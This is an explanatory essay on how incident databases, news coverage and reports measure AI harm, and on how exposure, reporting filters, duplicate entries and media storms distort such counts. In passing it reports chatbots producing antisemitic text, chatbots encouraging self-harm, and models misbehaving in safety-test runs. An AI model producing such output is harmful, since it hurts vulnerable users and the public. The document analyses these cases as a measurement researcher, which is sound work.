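# News Counts, Engagement Counts and User Reports as Measures of Harm from AI

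## What is counted, and what would make a count a measure of harm

Public claims about harm from artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on counts of news stories, incident database entries, user complaints, or a post's views and shares. People then take a rising total as a sign that AI is doing more damage. Each total is a proxy, meaning an easily counted quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Journalists and policymakers rely heavily on these proxies because nobody has a direct measurement of most harms from AI.

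One widely repeated figure comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that since 2020 has collected reports of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from a Stanford University institute, reports 362 incidents in the archive for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The yearly number stayed below 100 until 2022. The report also cites a monitor that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs by searching the world's news automatically. The monitor's monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026.

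Other publications have reused these counts. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts the AIID's yearly count, with a note that media reports probably miss many incidents. Booth's TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) opened with the archive's growth as evidence that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer. In the same article, Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, said that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. A trade-press article, Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, attributed the rise to the broader presence of AI in real-world settings. The same rise therefore has three proposed explanations: AI systems became more harmful, people used them more, or the press watched them more closely. All three may be true, and the figure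 of 362 doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Incidents, hazards and the things people count

There are three broad kinds of counts of AI harm. News counts include press mentions of AI harms and also most incident databases, which are compiled from news articles. Engagement counts are the views, likes, shares and replies that platforms log for online content. Filed reports are submitted by people or companies to a responsible party, such as a user's complaint or a crash report to a regulator. In an incident database each unit is an event, in a complaints file it is a person's decision to complain, and in an engagement count it is a click by someone who may have suffered no harm.

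Incident counts lack even an agreed unit. Wei and Heim (2025) noted in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged as of July 2025. They chose to include both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

The OECD's 2024 policy paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates actual harms from potential dangers, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the full definitions. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury to someone's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of legal protections for labour and intellectual property, or damage to property, communities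 or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) use a looser definition, under which an incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. They do not judge the truth of every factual claim in the reports they file. In August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. The AIID counts this as an incident, but under the OECD's wording it would be a hazard unless somebody was harmed. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues consulted the OECD's monitor for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so adding the hazards raises the total by 58%.

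The word "incident" also covers much more than malfunctions. The archive's founders chose it because "accident" and "failure" would have left out intended harms, while "hazard" and "threat" do not describe events, according to *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), the AI Incident Database's slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency. A fraud committed with a voice-cloning tool that works perfectly therefore adds to the count, as does a delivery robot's crash. Some people also apply the word to behaviour in testing. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which had caused no known harm in the real world. Mills also reported that even a small rate of misbehaviour produces such totals across hundreds of thousands of test runs.

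Social scientists would call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. The AIID's count is a decent measure of how many alleged AI harms and near harms its editors have found and filed. Whether it has any validity as a measure of harm depends on what someone wants to use it for.

### Four uses of a count

People use counts of AI harm for four purposes, and these make very different demands on the data.

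The least demanding use of a count is to show that a harm exists. One well-documented case is enough for this, and the size of the count adds nothing. But the case has to be true, and the only way to check is to read the sources, which an archive of alleged harms leaves to the reader.

Counts are also used to estimate how many people a harm has reached or how often it happens. This requires knowing what fraction of all cases the count contains. Without that fraction, a count can at best give a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues treat incident databases as a hard lower bound, arguing that the true number of harms cannot be smaller than the number on record. That is a little too strong for a database that includes near harms and unproven allegations, and they concede elsewhere that databases overcount some incidents. They have a better fallback argument, which is that so much harm goes unreported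 that even a somewhat inflated count is probably below the true number for most kinds of harm.

An analyst can read a trend from a count without knowing what fraction of harms it includes, as long as that fraction stays the same. A count that includes one in a thousand harms every year will double when the number of harms doubles. But if it includes one in a thousand this year and two in a thousand next year, it will double even if the number of harms has not changed.

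Ranking one harm against another is the hardest use of these counts to justify. If an archive contains more scams than biased hiring decisions, a reader can conclude that scams are more common only if both have about the same chance of being included, and there is rarely any reason to expect that.

### Exposure, harm rate and reporting propensity

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw incident count from any source mixes at least three things. Their point fits into a short identity:

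C = E × h × p

C is the count. E is exposure, the number of people, uses or conversations that could involve the harm. The harm rate, h, is the number of harms per unit of exposure. The reporting propensity, p, is the chance that a harm ends up in the count. For illustration, suppose people hold ten million conversations with a chatbot, one conversation in 100,000 does harm, and one harm in fifty reaches an archive. Then 100 harms occur and the archive gains two entries.

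In terms of this identity, "AI is doing more harm" can mean that the total number of harms, E × h, is rising or that the harm rate, h, is rising. Somebody planning services for victims needs the total, while somebody asking whether AI systems are getting safer needs the rate. When use is growing fast, the total can easily rise while the rate falls.

Between 2024 and 2025 the AIID's count grew from 233 to 362, a factor of 1.55. The factors by which E, h and p changed must multiply to 1.55. If exposure tripled and propensity held steady, the harm rate changed by a factor of 1.55 / 3, or 0.52, so it fell by about half. If exposure tripled and propensity halved, the harm rate changed by a factor of 1.55 / (3 × 0.5), or 1.04, so it barely changed. The table gives these two cases and three others, all of which fit the published figures equally well.

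| Exposure | Reporting propensity | Implied harm rate | Implied total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 3 | unchanged | × 0.52 | × 1.55 |
| × 3 | × 0.5 | × 1.04 | × 3.11 |
| × 3 | × 2 | × 0.26 | × 0.78 |
| unchanged | unchanged | × 1.55 | × 1.55 |
| unchanged | × 1.55 | unchanged | unchanged |

In the third row, total harm fell by about a fifth in a year when the archive grew by more than half. In the second row, total harm tripled, and the archive badly understated the increase. The arithmetic doesn't make either error more likely, though people who distrust the count tend to think only of the first.

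A tripling of exposure is plausible for at least some systems. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that miles driven by automated vehicles rose about 3.3 times between 2024 and 2025, while US crash reports for these vehicles rose from 537 to 1,021. The direction of p is harder to guess. Press scrutiny pushes it up, as Atherton told Booth. But Stanford HAI notes that human review slows the addition of entries to the AIID, so a flood of new cases could lower the share that gets in. Reporters may also lose interest in repetitive cases, such as fake celebrity endorsements. That is a guess, but the identity shows how such a loss of interest would affect the figures.

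The founders of the AI Incident Database (AIID) modelled it on aviation, where deaths can be measured against exposure, in passenger miles. According to the AIID's rationale, air deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Almost every death in an air crash reaches an official record, so the reporting propensity, p, stays near 1, and deaths per passenger mile are close to a pure harm rate. The AIID's own yearly total is not adjusted for exposure, and its reporting propensity is unknown.

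The overall count would be hard to give a denominator, because the archive covers robotaxis, voice clones, chatbots and hiring software together. Miles are the natural unit of exposure for robotaxis but make no sense for the others. Strictly, the identity holds for one kind of harm at a time, and the overall count is the sum of such products across many kinds of harm.

A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey offers a rough check on the AIID's count. The share who said their organisations had experienced AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AIID's count rose by 55%. This does not establish that the rate of harm stayed the same. Among organisations with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%, so the number of incidents per organisation may well have risen. The survey also misses harm that managers would not know about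 from their own firms, such as a pensioner losing savings to a deepfake.

For simplicity, the identity leaves out a fourth factor, which is the number of entries each recorded harm generates. Duplicates push this number above one, and entries that cover many harms push it below one. In mid-2026, for example, AIID editors added a single entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly over benign images. They added two entries for two delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters within two days of each other.

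Composite entries, which cover a pattern, a study or a trend story instead of one event, distort the number further. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The rest were mostly repeated coverage, lawsuits over the same events, and articles about the problem in general.

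### When a stable bias cancels

If the propensity is low but constant, it drops out of any comparison between two periods. Dividing one year's identity by another's makes this plain:

C₂ / C₁ = (E₂h₂ / E₁h₁) × (p₂ / p₁)

When p₂ equals p₁, the last term is 1, and the count grows by the same factor as total harm, even if few of the harms were recorded. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more robust than levels, provided the measurement protocol stays fixed. This gives only the trend in total harm. To find the trend in the harm rate, the analyst still has to divide by the growth in exposure.

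Incident counts often fail the condition because the counting method or the search effort changes. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, when language models took over the sorting of news events, and its staff have been re-annotating older entries to keep the series consistent. At the AIID, the search effort has changed more than the rules. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes how reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press, including earlier coverage, for incidents that foreign media had ignored. The archive gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 109 in Atherton's roundup for the previous three months. Going by their titles, at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Without them, the increase falls from 36% to 22% or less. These additions could have happened without any change in Kosovo, because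 one editor had decided to look there. Atherton acknowledges this and warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harms occur.

Late entries also affect yearly totals. One incident added in that period, about five years after it happened, was a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 in which police allegedly relied on a facial recognition lead. Because editors keep adding incidents to past years, Stanford HAI cautions that its yearly totals may not match the archive's current ones. The most recent year has had the least time to receive late entries, which by itself would make growth look slower than it is.

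An archive's count can rise while the number of harms falls, even if the share of each kind of harm that reaches the archive stays the same. Suppose the archive records half of all cases of a conspicuous harm and one in 2,000 cases of a quiet one. In the first year there are 100 conspicuous harms and 100,000 quiet ones, so the archive gains 50 entries of each kind. In the second year there are 200 conspicuous harms and 50,000 quiet ones, so it gains 100 entries of the first kind and 25 of the second. The count has risen by a quarter, from 100 to 125, while the number of harms has fallen by about half. This happens because the mix of harms has shifted toward the conspicuous kind, which raises the overall share of cases that reaches the archive.

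The mix of incidents in the AIID has shifted. Booth reports that before 2023 autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often, and that since then incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. In 2025 reports of misinformation and discrimination fell, while reports of harmful interactions between people and chatbots rose. A deepfake of a celebrity is probably easier to notice than a discriminatory algorithm. If so, some of the growth in the overall count comes from this change in the mix, and a trend within one narrow kind of harm is safer to interpret than the total count.

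### Six filters between a harm and a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. A harm has to pass all six to be recorded, so the propensity p is the product of the pass rates at each filter.

- Detection: somebody can notice the harm, and does.
- Attribution: somebody recognises that an AI system had a part in it.
- Recording: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
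- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks the report up.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Some AI failures are very easy to count. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI had built into the social network X, produced antisemitic text and praise for Hitler when users prompted it, shortly after an update had loosened its safety filters. According to Stanford HAI, screenshots spread across the platform within hours, and xAI removed the content and issued a statement. This was a discrete event with a date, the text appeared in public, and an AI system had clearly written it. Users recorded the text themselves and immediately published it in English on a network that reporters watch.

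At the other end, Mengesha and colleagues place a credit-scoring model, used in a non-English-speaking country, that penalises people who live in certain postcodes. An applicant sees only her own refusal and may never learn that a model made the decision. The lender's files hold the scores, but nobody has labelled them as a harm, and the lender has strong reasons to keep them private. No single claimant has the money to sue, and no journalist takes up the story. Eventually the lender replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

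The table gives invented numbers for the two cases. Each number is the chance that a harm passes a filter if it has passed the filters above it.

| Filter | Shocking chatbot output | Biased credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Capture | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Scope | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| All six (p) | 0.53 | 0.00008 |

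The chatbot failure has a nine-in-ten chance of passing each stage, which gives it a slightly better than even chance of becoming an entry. Only one credit refusal in 12,500 would become an entry, although its chance of passing any single stage is never worse than one in twenty. Out of 100,000 harms of each kind, the archive would hold about 53,000 chatbot failures and eight credit refusals. This is selection bias, the distortion that arises because some harms are likelier to be counted than others, and it is so severe here because the chances at each stage multiply. A ranking drawn from such an archive would make chatbot failures look thousands of times more common than credit refusals, when the example assumes they are equally common.

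Nobody has measured all six probabilities for any real harm, but there is evidence on individual filters. For attribution, Booth reports that in more than a third of incidents since 2023 the developer of the AI system was unknown. Atherton attributes this to coverage that, when a scam circulates on Facebook, implicates Meta as the platform's owner but doesn't mention the tool that made the scam. These incidents entered the archive because somebody suspected AI, and there are no entries to study for incidents where nobody did.

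Disclosure is the filter that companies influence most, and they seldom disclose incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents from three public databases with the US securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk in 67% of cases involving system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of those involving harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem or to democratic processes. US law requires these filings to cover risks that matter to investors, which explains much of the gap. Because all 1,901 incidents had reached a public database, the study cannot show how many others stayed hidden. It does suggest that databases depend on outsiders for nearly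 everything they hold, and that a harm is unlikely to be disclosed unless a journalist, litigant or vocal victim draws attention to it.

The scope filter can exclude a harm completely, however well documented it is. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, part of a project that uses a language model to grade the severity of AIID entries, warns that its scale rates single incidents and so misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as labour displacement. A worker whose occupation shrinks over five years has suffered no event that an editor could date and file. For such harms p is close to zero by definition, so a lack of entries is not evidence that no harm occurred.

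The filters also affect trends. Suppose a few newspapers assign reporters to algorithmic lending, and the chance of disclosure in the credit example rises from 0.05 to 0.2. The count of credit harms quadruples, although lenders treat applicants exactly as before. By contrast, the chatbot count would not quite double even if every harm passed all six of its filters. A change in reporting can therefore most easily produce steep growth from a very low base, which is also the pattern that usually draws headlines.

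## How news stories become incident counts

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) and the AIID both depend on journalism, so a harm that no news outlet covers will rarely appear in either. Human editors at the AIID read the reports that contributors send in, whereas AIM is almost entirely automated. The OECD has published AIM's procedure, and nearly every step in it can raise or lower the count.

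### From article to entry

AIM gets its articles from Event Registry, a service that collects news from around the world and groups articles about the same happening into clusters called events. Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's methodology. It tags each event with concepts, and AIM retrieves only events with tags related to AI, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars. AIM will probably not retrieve a story about a benefits office that wrongly cut people's payments if the reporters never mention an algorithm.

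A small language model (GPT-4o mini) then discards events that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one (GPT-4o) uses a summary of each remaining event to label it an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models also do this for each article, and the event gets the most common label. An event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards, even if the third reports that somebody was hurt. The label therefore depends partly on how journalists framed the story.

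About 1,000 AI-related events go through this sorting every day. The methodology page gives their yield as around 10 incidents or hazards a day but, a few lines later, gives AIM's average as 30 detected a day, without explaining the difference. The higher figure fits recent growth better. AIM held 14,530 incidents and hazards when Mengesha and colleagues consulted it, around May 2026, and the live list on the OECD's *AIM* page showed about 19,660 in early December. That is around 25 new entries a day, though some may be older events added late.

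By either figure, the models reject about 97% or more of the events, so small error rates can change the count substantially. Suppose 10 of the day's 1,000 events are real incidents or hazards, and the models find all 10 but also wrongly accept 1% of the other 990. AIM then gains about 20 entries, about half of them false. If a better model halved the error rate, the count would fall by about a quarter even though the number of real incidents and hazards stayed the same. The methodology gives no error rates for the current models.

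The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the software that AIM used before November 2024 and includes test results. The software analyzed one sentence at a time. For each pair of named things in a sentence, such as Tesla and Autopilot, it estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving both. Its developers trained it on 766 examples of incidents and 996 sentences that resembled incidents but weren't. In a test on examples not used in training, 89% of the sentences it flagged described real incidents, and it flagged 90% of the sentences that did.

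Those are good scores, but 72% of the test examples were real incidents. If the share in the daily news was anything like today's 1% to 3%, a much larger share of what the software flagged would have been false than in the test. The false examples in the test were deliberately hard, which makes the problem somewhat smaller. The software was much worse at identifying the type of harm, which it got right only 57% of the time, so any ranking of harm types based on AIM's data from that period relied on labels that were often wrong.

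The definition of an incident also changed in November 2024. The old definition covered only unexpected or unintended events, which, read literally, excludes a scammer's successful use of a cloned voice. The current one includes any use of AI that leads to harm. Until the OECD finishes re-annotating its older entries, a trend line that crosses November 2024 combines counts made in two different ways.

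Once an event passes the sorting stage, another model (o3-mini) writes a title and summary and fills in the country, the type of harm, its severity and the groups affected. It works from three articles, prioritizing the highest-ranked outlets in each country. It does this only once, when the event enters AIM, so if an injured person later dies, the entry may still describe an injury.

The last step should prevent double counting. Software converts the new summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the ten existing entries with the most similar lists. The language model then checks whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it finds no match, the count rises by one.

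This step sometimes splits one event into several entries and sometimes combines separate stories into one. On December 4, 2026, AIM added two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which investors feared AI might make insecure. Three more entries from that day and the next covered reactions by the crypto exchange Binance, by Google and Mozilla, and by bank regulators to the same worry about encryption. But a single entry combined Samsung's plans for a humanoid robot, proposed Chinese rules on emotional attachment to robots, and a Chinese company's work on military robots.

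These were among the 20 newest entries on the list. Twelve of the 20 were hazards, including public warnings from Bill Gates and from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Only two of the eight incidents clearly describe a single new event in which somebody used AI to do harm: a student in South Korea cheated in exams, and a fabric seller in Vietnam copied a designer's work. A third was a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff stopped before the victim lost any money. The other five were a story about phishing in Hungary, an estimate of fraud losses in Brazil, new Chinese rules on insider trading, news of a planned EU investigation into earlier events, and allegations that US officials had obstructed inquiries into chip smuggling. Twenty entries are a small sample, but they make it hard to treat AIM's total as a count of harmful events. The page now describes AIM as a "media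 discourse monitor", which seems accurate.

### One death, several entries

AIM keeps adding articles to an event for four days. The OECD chose this window to capture the peak of coverage, and it acknowledges that later articles are likely to enter as separate events. A death in March could therefore produce one entry when the family speaks to a reporter, another when it sues in June, and a third when the company settles the following January. The merging step may combine some of these entries, but it may miss others because a summary of a settlement doesn't look much like a summary of a death.

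Mengesha and colleagues' search for self-harm cases involving chatbots shows how much this can matter. They searched both AIM and the AIID, and for the AIID a language model estimated how many harms each matching entry represented. The table compares the results from the two archives.

| What the analyst counts | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM: matching entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| AIM: individual cases | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
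| AIM: harms in those cases | 1 | 4 | × 4 |
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| AIID: individual cases | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| AIID: harms that all entries stand for | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | × 5,000 to × 55,000 |

The measured increase is threefold, almost tenfold or a factor of thousands, depending on the row. Individual cases tripled in both archives. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but a rise from one case to three could easily be chance, and the archives draw on much of the same press coverage.

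The wide range in the last row comes from composite entries. The AIID's 12 entries for 2025 consisted of six individual cases, three reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three composites. One composite covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and another an assessment of chatbot personas, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. These two entries supplied almost all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

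Deleting the composites is correct for a count of events but would be a mistake when estimating the scale of the problem. OpenAI's statement draws on the company's own usage data and provides far more information about scale than six individual cases do. Mengesha and colleagues used such data to produce an estimate of millions of conversations a year.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the AIID's human editors have the same difficulty deciding what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm began to do harm, and the harm continued long afterwards because many of the children went into foster care. The AIID has one entry for the scandal, but its editors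 could have argued for one per family. Some Tesla crashes have their own entries, while a single entry covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal crashes.

Generative AI makes the choice of unit more important, because one system can repeat the same harm quickly. The editors have proposed filing near-identical cases as "variants" of a known incident, which would keep the archive manageable but stop its total from rising when a harm spreads. TIME cited an estimate that Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which would be about 160,000 in a day. An editor could reasonably file the whole episode as one incident.

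### Which harms become news

Harms pass the six filters most easily when they are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously due to AI. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it also helps if the victim is an individual who speaks English, has money and complains loudly, and if the harm occurs in a regulated sector, where an official may investigate, or in a field that currently interests journalists.

In May 2024, AIAAIC, a third public database of AI incidents and controversies, had 905 entries, of which 424 concerned the United States alone, compared with 53 for China and 21 for India (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*). American companies deploy a great deal of AI, so some of this gap may be real. But India has about four times as many people as the US, and it seems very unlikely to suffer only a twentieth of the harm. The AIID's three most common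 sources were The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times, and the rest of the top eight were also British or American outlets or the news agency Reuters. AIM's automated search seems to cover other countries better, as only eight of its 20 newest entries in December 2026 concerned the US.

Slow harms, which form no single event, hardly appear in the databases. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, pooled the AIID and AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Malicious use, mostly of deepfakes, contributed to 198 of them, and the resources that AI systems consume contributed to three. AIAAIC's definition requires an incident to be sudden, but Li and colleagues point out that a loss of critical thinking or a contribution to global warming takes months or years to measure. They also suspect that deepfake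 impersonations are over-reported because they are sensational and easy to understand, while students and employees who secretly use AI have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Counts of harm to workers depend heavily on the choice of database. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched AIM and the AIID in August 2024 and found 600 worker-related incidents in the first and 57 labour-related incidents in the second. The AIM search was limited to the United States since January 2023, but it relied on an automatic label for affected workers that also included people who build AI systems. The AIID search covered every country and year, but Ledford read the results by hand and kept fewer than half of the incidents that matched the keywords.

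The selection was strict partly because Ledford excluded harms that had not yet happened. In AIM, 35% of the 600 entries were future threats. Without them, about 390 remain, still almost seven times the AIID's figure. AIM's worker-related entries also clustered in arts and entertainment, and Ledford cites the Hollywood strikes as a story that got heavy coverage regardless of how exposed the industry's workers were. A policymaker who used AIM to find out which workers AI was harming might have concluded that they were mainly actors and screenwriters.

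The overall totals differ just as much. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two, AIM held 9,218 incidents and the AIID 1,460. Agarwal and Nene report that on the same day in May 2024 the AIID held 657 entries and AIAAIC 905, even though both accept submissions from the public and review them before publication. None of these totals is wrong under its database's own rules, so a figure for "the number of AI incidents" is meaningful only if it names the database.

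### Tests of the news against independent records

Most AI harms have no independent record to check the news against. Causes of death are recorded, though, and researchers have been comparing those records with press coverage since the 1970s. *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (Combs and Slovic, 1979) examined two American newspapers, one on each coast, in alternate months for a year. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, yet the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, or around 50 times as many per death. Diseases also killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides, but homicides received about three times as many articles, or nearly 300 times as many per death.

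*Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Our World in Data, 2025) compared US deaths in 2023 with articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and Fox News. It covered the 12 leading causes of death plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of these deaths but 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. In The New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times its share.

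The terrorism ratio is misleading. It compares 16 deaths in the United States with articles that also covered terrorism in foreign conflicts, in the year Hamas attacked Israel. The general pattern is more reliable. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025), the technical note behind the article, explains that the analysis left out articles that mentioned a cause of death only once, which removed many obituaries. A repeat of the analysis with more than 200 US news sources gave similar results.

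The three outlets have very different politics, but their coverage was skewed in much the same way. A second news-based database may therefore do little to fill the gaps in the first, because if one newsroom finds a harm too dull to cover, others probably will too.

Sociologists who count protests from newspaper reports can check their counts against police records. Oliver and Myers did this for one small US city in 1994 in *How Events Enter the Public Sphere* (1999). Police recorded 382 public events that year, and the local newspapers covered 32% of them, favouring large events, events in central locations and events involving conflict. Earl, Martin and colleagues reviewed research of this kind in *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* (2004). They distinguished selection bias, which affects which events get reported, from description bias, which affects how they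 are reported. Selection was heavily skewed, but reporters mostly got the basic facts right, and Earl and colleagues concluded that newspaper data were still good enough for research.

If the same is true of AI, news-based archives are much better at showing that a harm exists than at showing how common it is. The comparison makes AI archives look a little more reliable than they are, though, because a reporter can easily confirm that a march took place but may never be able to establish that a chatbot contributed to a suicide.

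Selective reporting can also create a pattern that looks like cause and effect. Earlier research using news reports from Africa had found more violence in areas with mobile phone coverage. Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, compared news-based records of violence in Afghanistan with the US military's own logs. Violence was more likely to reach the news where there was phone coverage, so at least part of the apparent link between phones and violence could come from reporting. Counts of AI incidents probably have a similar bias. A chatbot user can send a journalist a screenshot of the conversation, while someone an algorithm has turned down for a loan usually has nothing to send, so comparing incident counts for the two technologies would partly measure who has evidence to show.

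### What the databases are for

The people who run these databases know about most of these problems, and measuring harm was never their main aim. Paeth and colleagues write that the AIID exists to make similar incidents less likely to recur. It was partly modelled on a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which gives each flaw a single identifier however many computers it affects. An engineer who wants to avoid repeating a failure needs a clear account of what went wrong, and it matters little whether the archive holds 2% or 20% of similar cases. The AIID's preference for new kinds of failure may even help for this purpose.

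The OECD defends AIM as incomplete but better than nothing. In its methodology, it describes the reported incidents and hazards as a subset of all incidents and hazards, and as "a useful starting point" for evidence. When it launched AIM, it described incidents in the media as "only the tip of the iceberg". This again treats the count as a minimum, which is reasonable once someone has removed the duplicates, hazards and unproven cases.

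However, a rise in the minimum count of AI incidents doesn't establish that incidents themselves are increasing. The OECD blurred this distinction in its launch post, claiming in the first heading that AI incidents "are increasing rapidly worldwide" but referring in the text underneath only to an increase in reports.

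## Attention cycles and the trend in AI harm

AIM's average monthly count more than tripled, from 92 incidents in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). Some of that growth probably reflects a real increase in harm, since many more people now use AI. But press interest in a problem also rises and falls for reasons other than changes in the problem itself, and scholars described this long before anyone counted AI incidents.

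### Downs's five stages

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public attention to most domestic problems goes through an "issue-attention cycle" that doesn't follow changes in the problems themselves. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Downs thought conditions are usually far worse at this stage than when the public takes notice, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. Then, after a series of dramatic events, the public discovers the problem and becomes alarmed, but also euphorically confident that society can solve it quickly.

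In the third stage, people gradually realise how much it would take to solve the problem, partly because the arrangements behind it also benefit many people. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer problem usually enters its own stage of discovery. The post-problem stage is a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. Most of the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the excitement survive, and attention stays higher on average than before the discovery.

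If an incident count followed this cycle exactly, it would be low when harm was at its worst and would rise steeply after harm had begun to ease. It would then settle above its starting level even if the harm had nearly disappeared.

Downs based his cycle on his interpretation of American politics, not on a model fitted to data, so it can't be used to correct a count. He also thought it applied only to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. A faulty algorithm that cuts some people's welfare payments while saving taxpayers money meets all three conditions. Mass unemployment caused by AI would not meet the first, and the public might not lose interest in it.

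### How one event lowers the bar for others

Downs's cycle can take years, but press attention can also change within days. *Two Faces of Media Attention* (Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave, 2014) defines a media storm as a sudden surge in news coverage of an item that produces high attention for a sustained period. *When it Rains, it Pours* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2023) found that a typical storm in the American press peaks within a few days and lasts at least two weeks.

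Thousands of articles about one death should add only a few entries to AIM, so a media storm affects the count mainly through coverage of other events. Litterer and colleagues discuss two main explanations for storms, one of which is that editors lower their threshold for what counts as news and cover similar events they would otherwise have ignored.

There is good evidence for this effect. *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm* (Vasterman, 2018) describes a 1995 study by Kepplinger and Habermeier of events that happen regardless of press coverage, such as earthquakes and major traffic accidents. After a prominent case, the media reported similar events much more often than before, and the researchers could check this against the actual number of events. Similarly, Hellmeier, Weidmann and Rød argue that a widely covered protest temporarily lowers the threshold for covering later ones.

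A media storm can also start from a few small stories. Vasterman recounts Mark Fishman's 1978 study of a "crime wave" against the elderly. The wave began when one television reporter combined three small stories under a single theme, and other reporters then looked for crimes that fitted it. In such waves, the number of stories rises sharply while the number of crimes stays the same or falls.

Police killings in the United States show how large the gap between news coverage and the number of events can become. The New York Times ran just over 100 articles a year on police use of deadly force in the decade before 2014. It ran 705 in 2014, when an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, and 1,525 in 2020, when an officer killed George Floyd, but coverage returned to its old level in between. Since 2010, police have killed an estimated 1,300 to 2,100 people a year. According to UC Davis' *What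 Is a Media Storm?*, Floyd's death led Boydstun to study why some events set off a media storm when very similar ones do not.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose chatbots contribute to 100 serious harms every month, and reporters normally write about the two worst. After a widely covered suicide, they write about the ten worst. The count of incidents rises fivefold although the number of harms hasn't changed.

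An analyst could check for this by looking at how severe the recorded cases are and when they happened. If harm had really risen fivefold and the bar had stayed where it was, the cases would be about as serious as before. If the bar had fallen, the average case would be milder. More of the cases would probably also be old, because reporters looking for examples search the past as well as the present.

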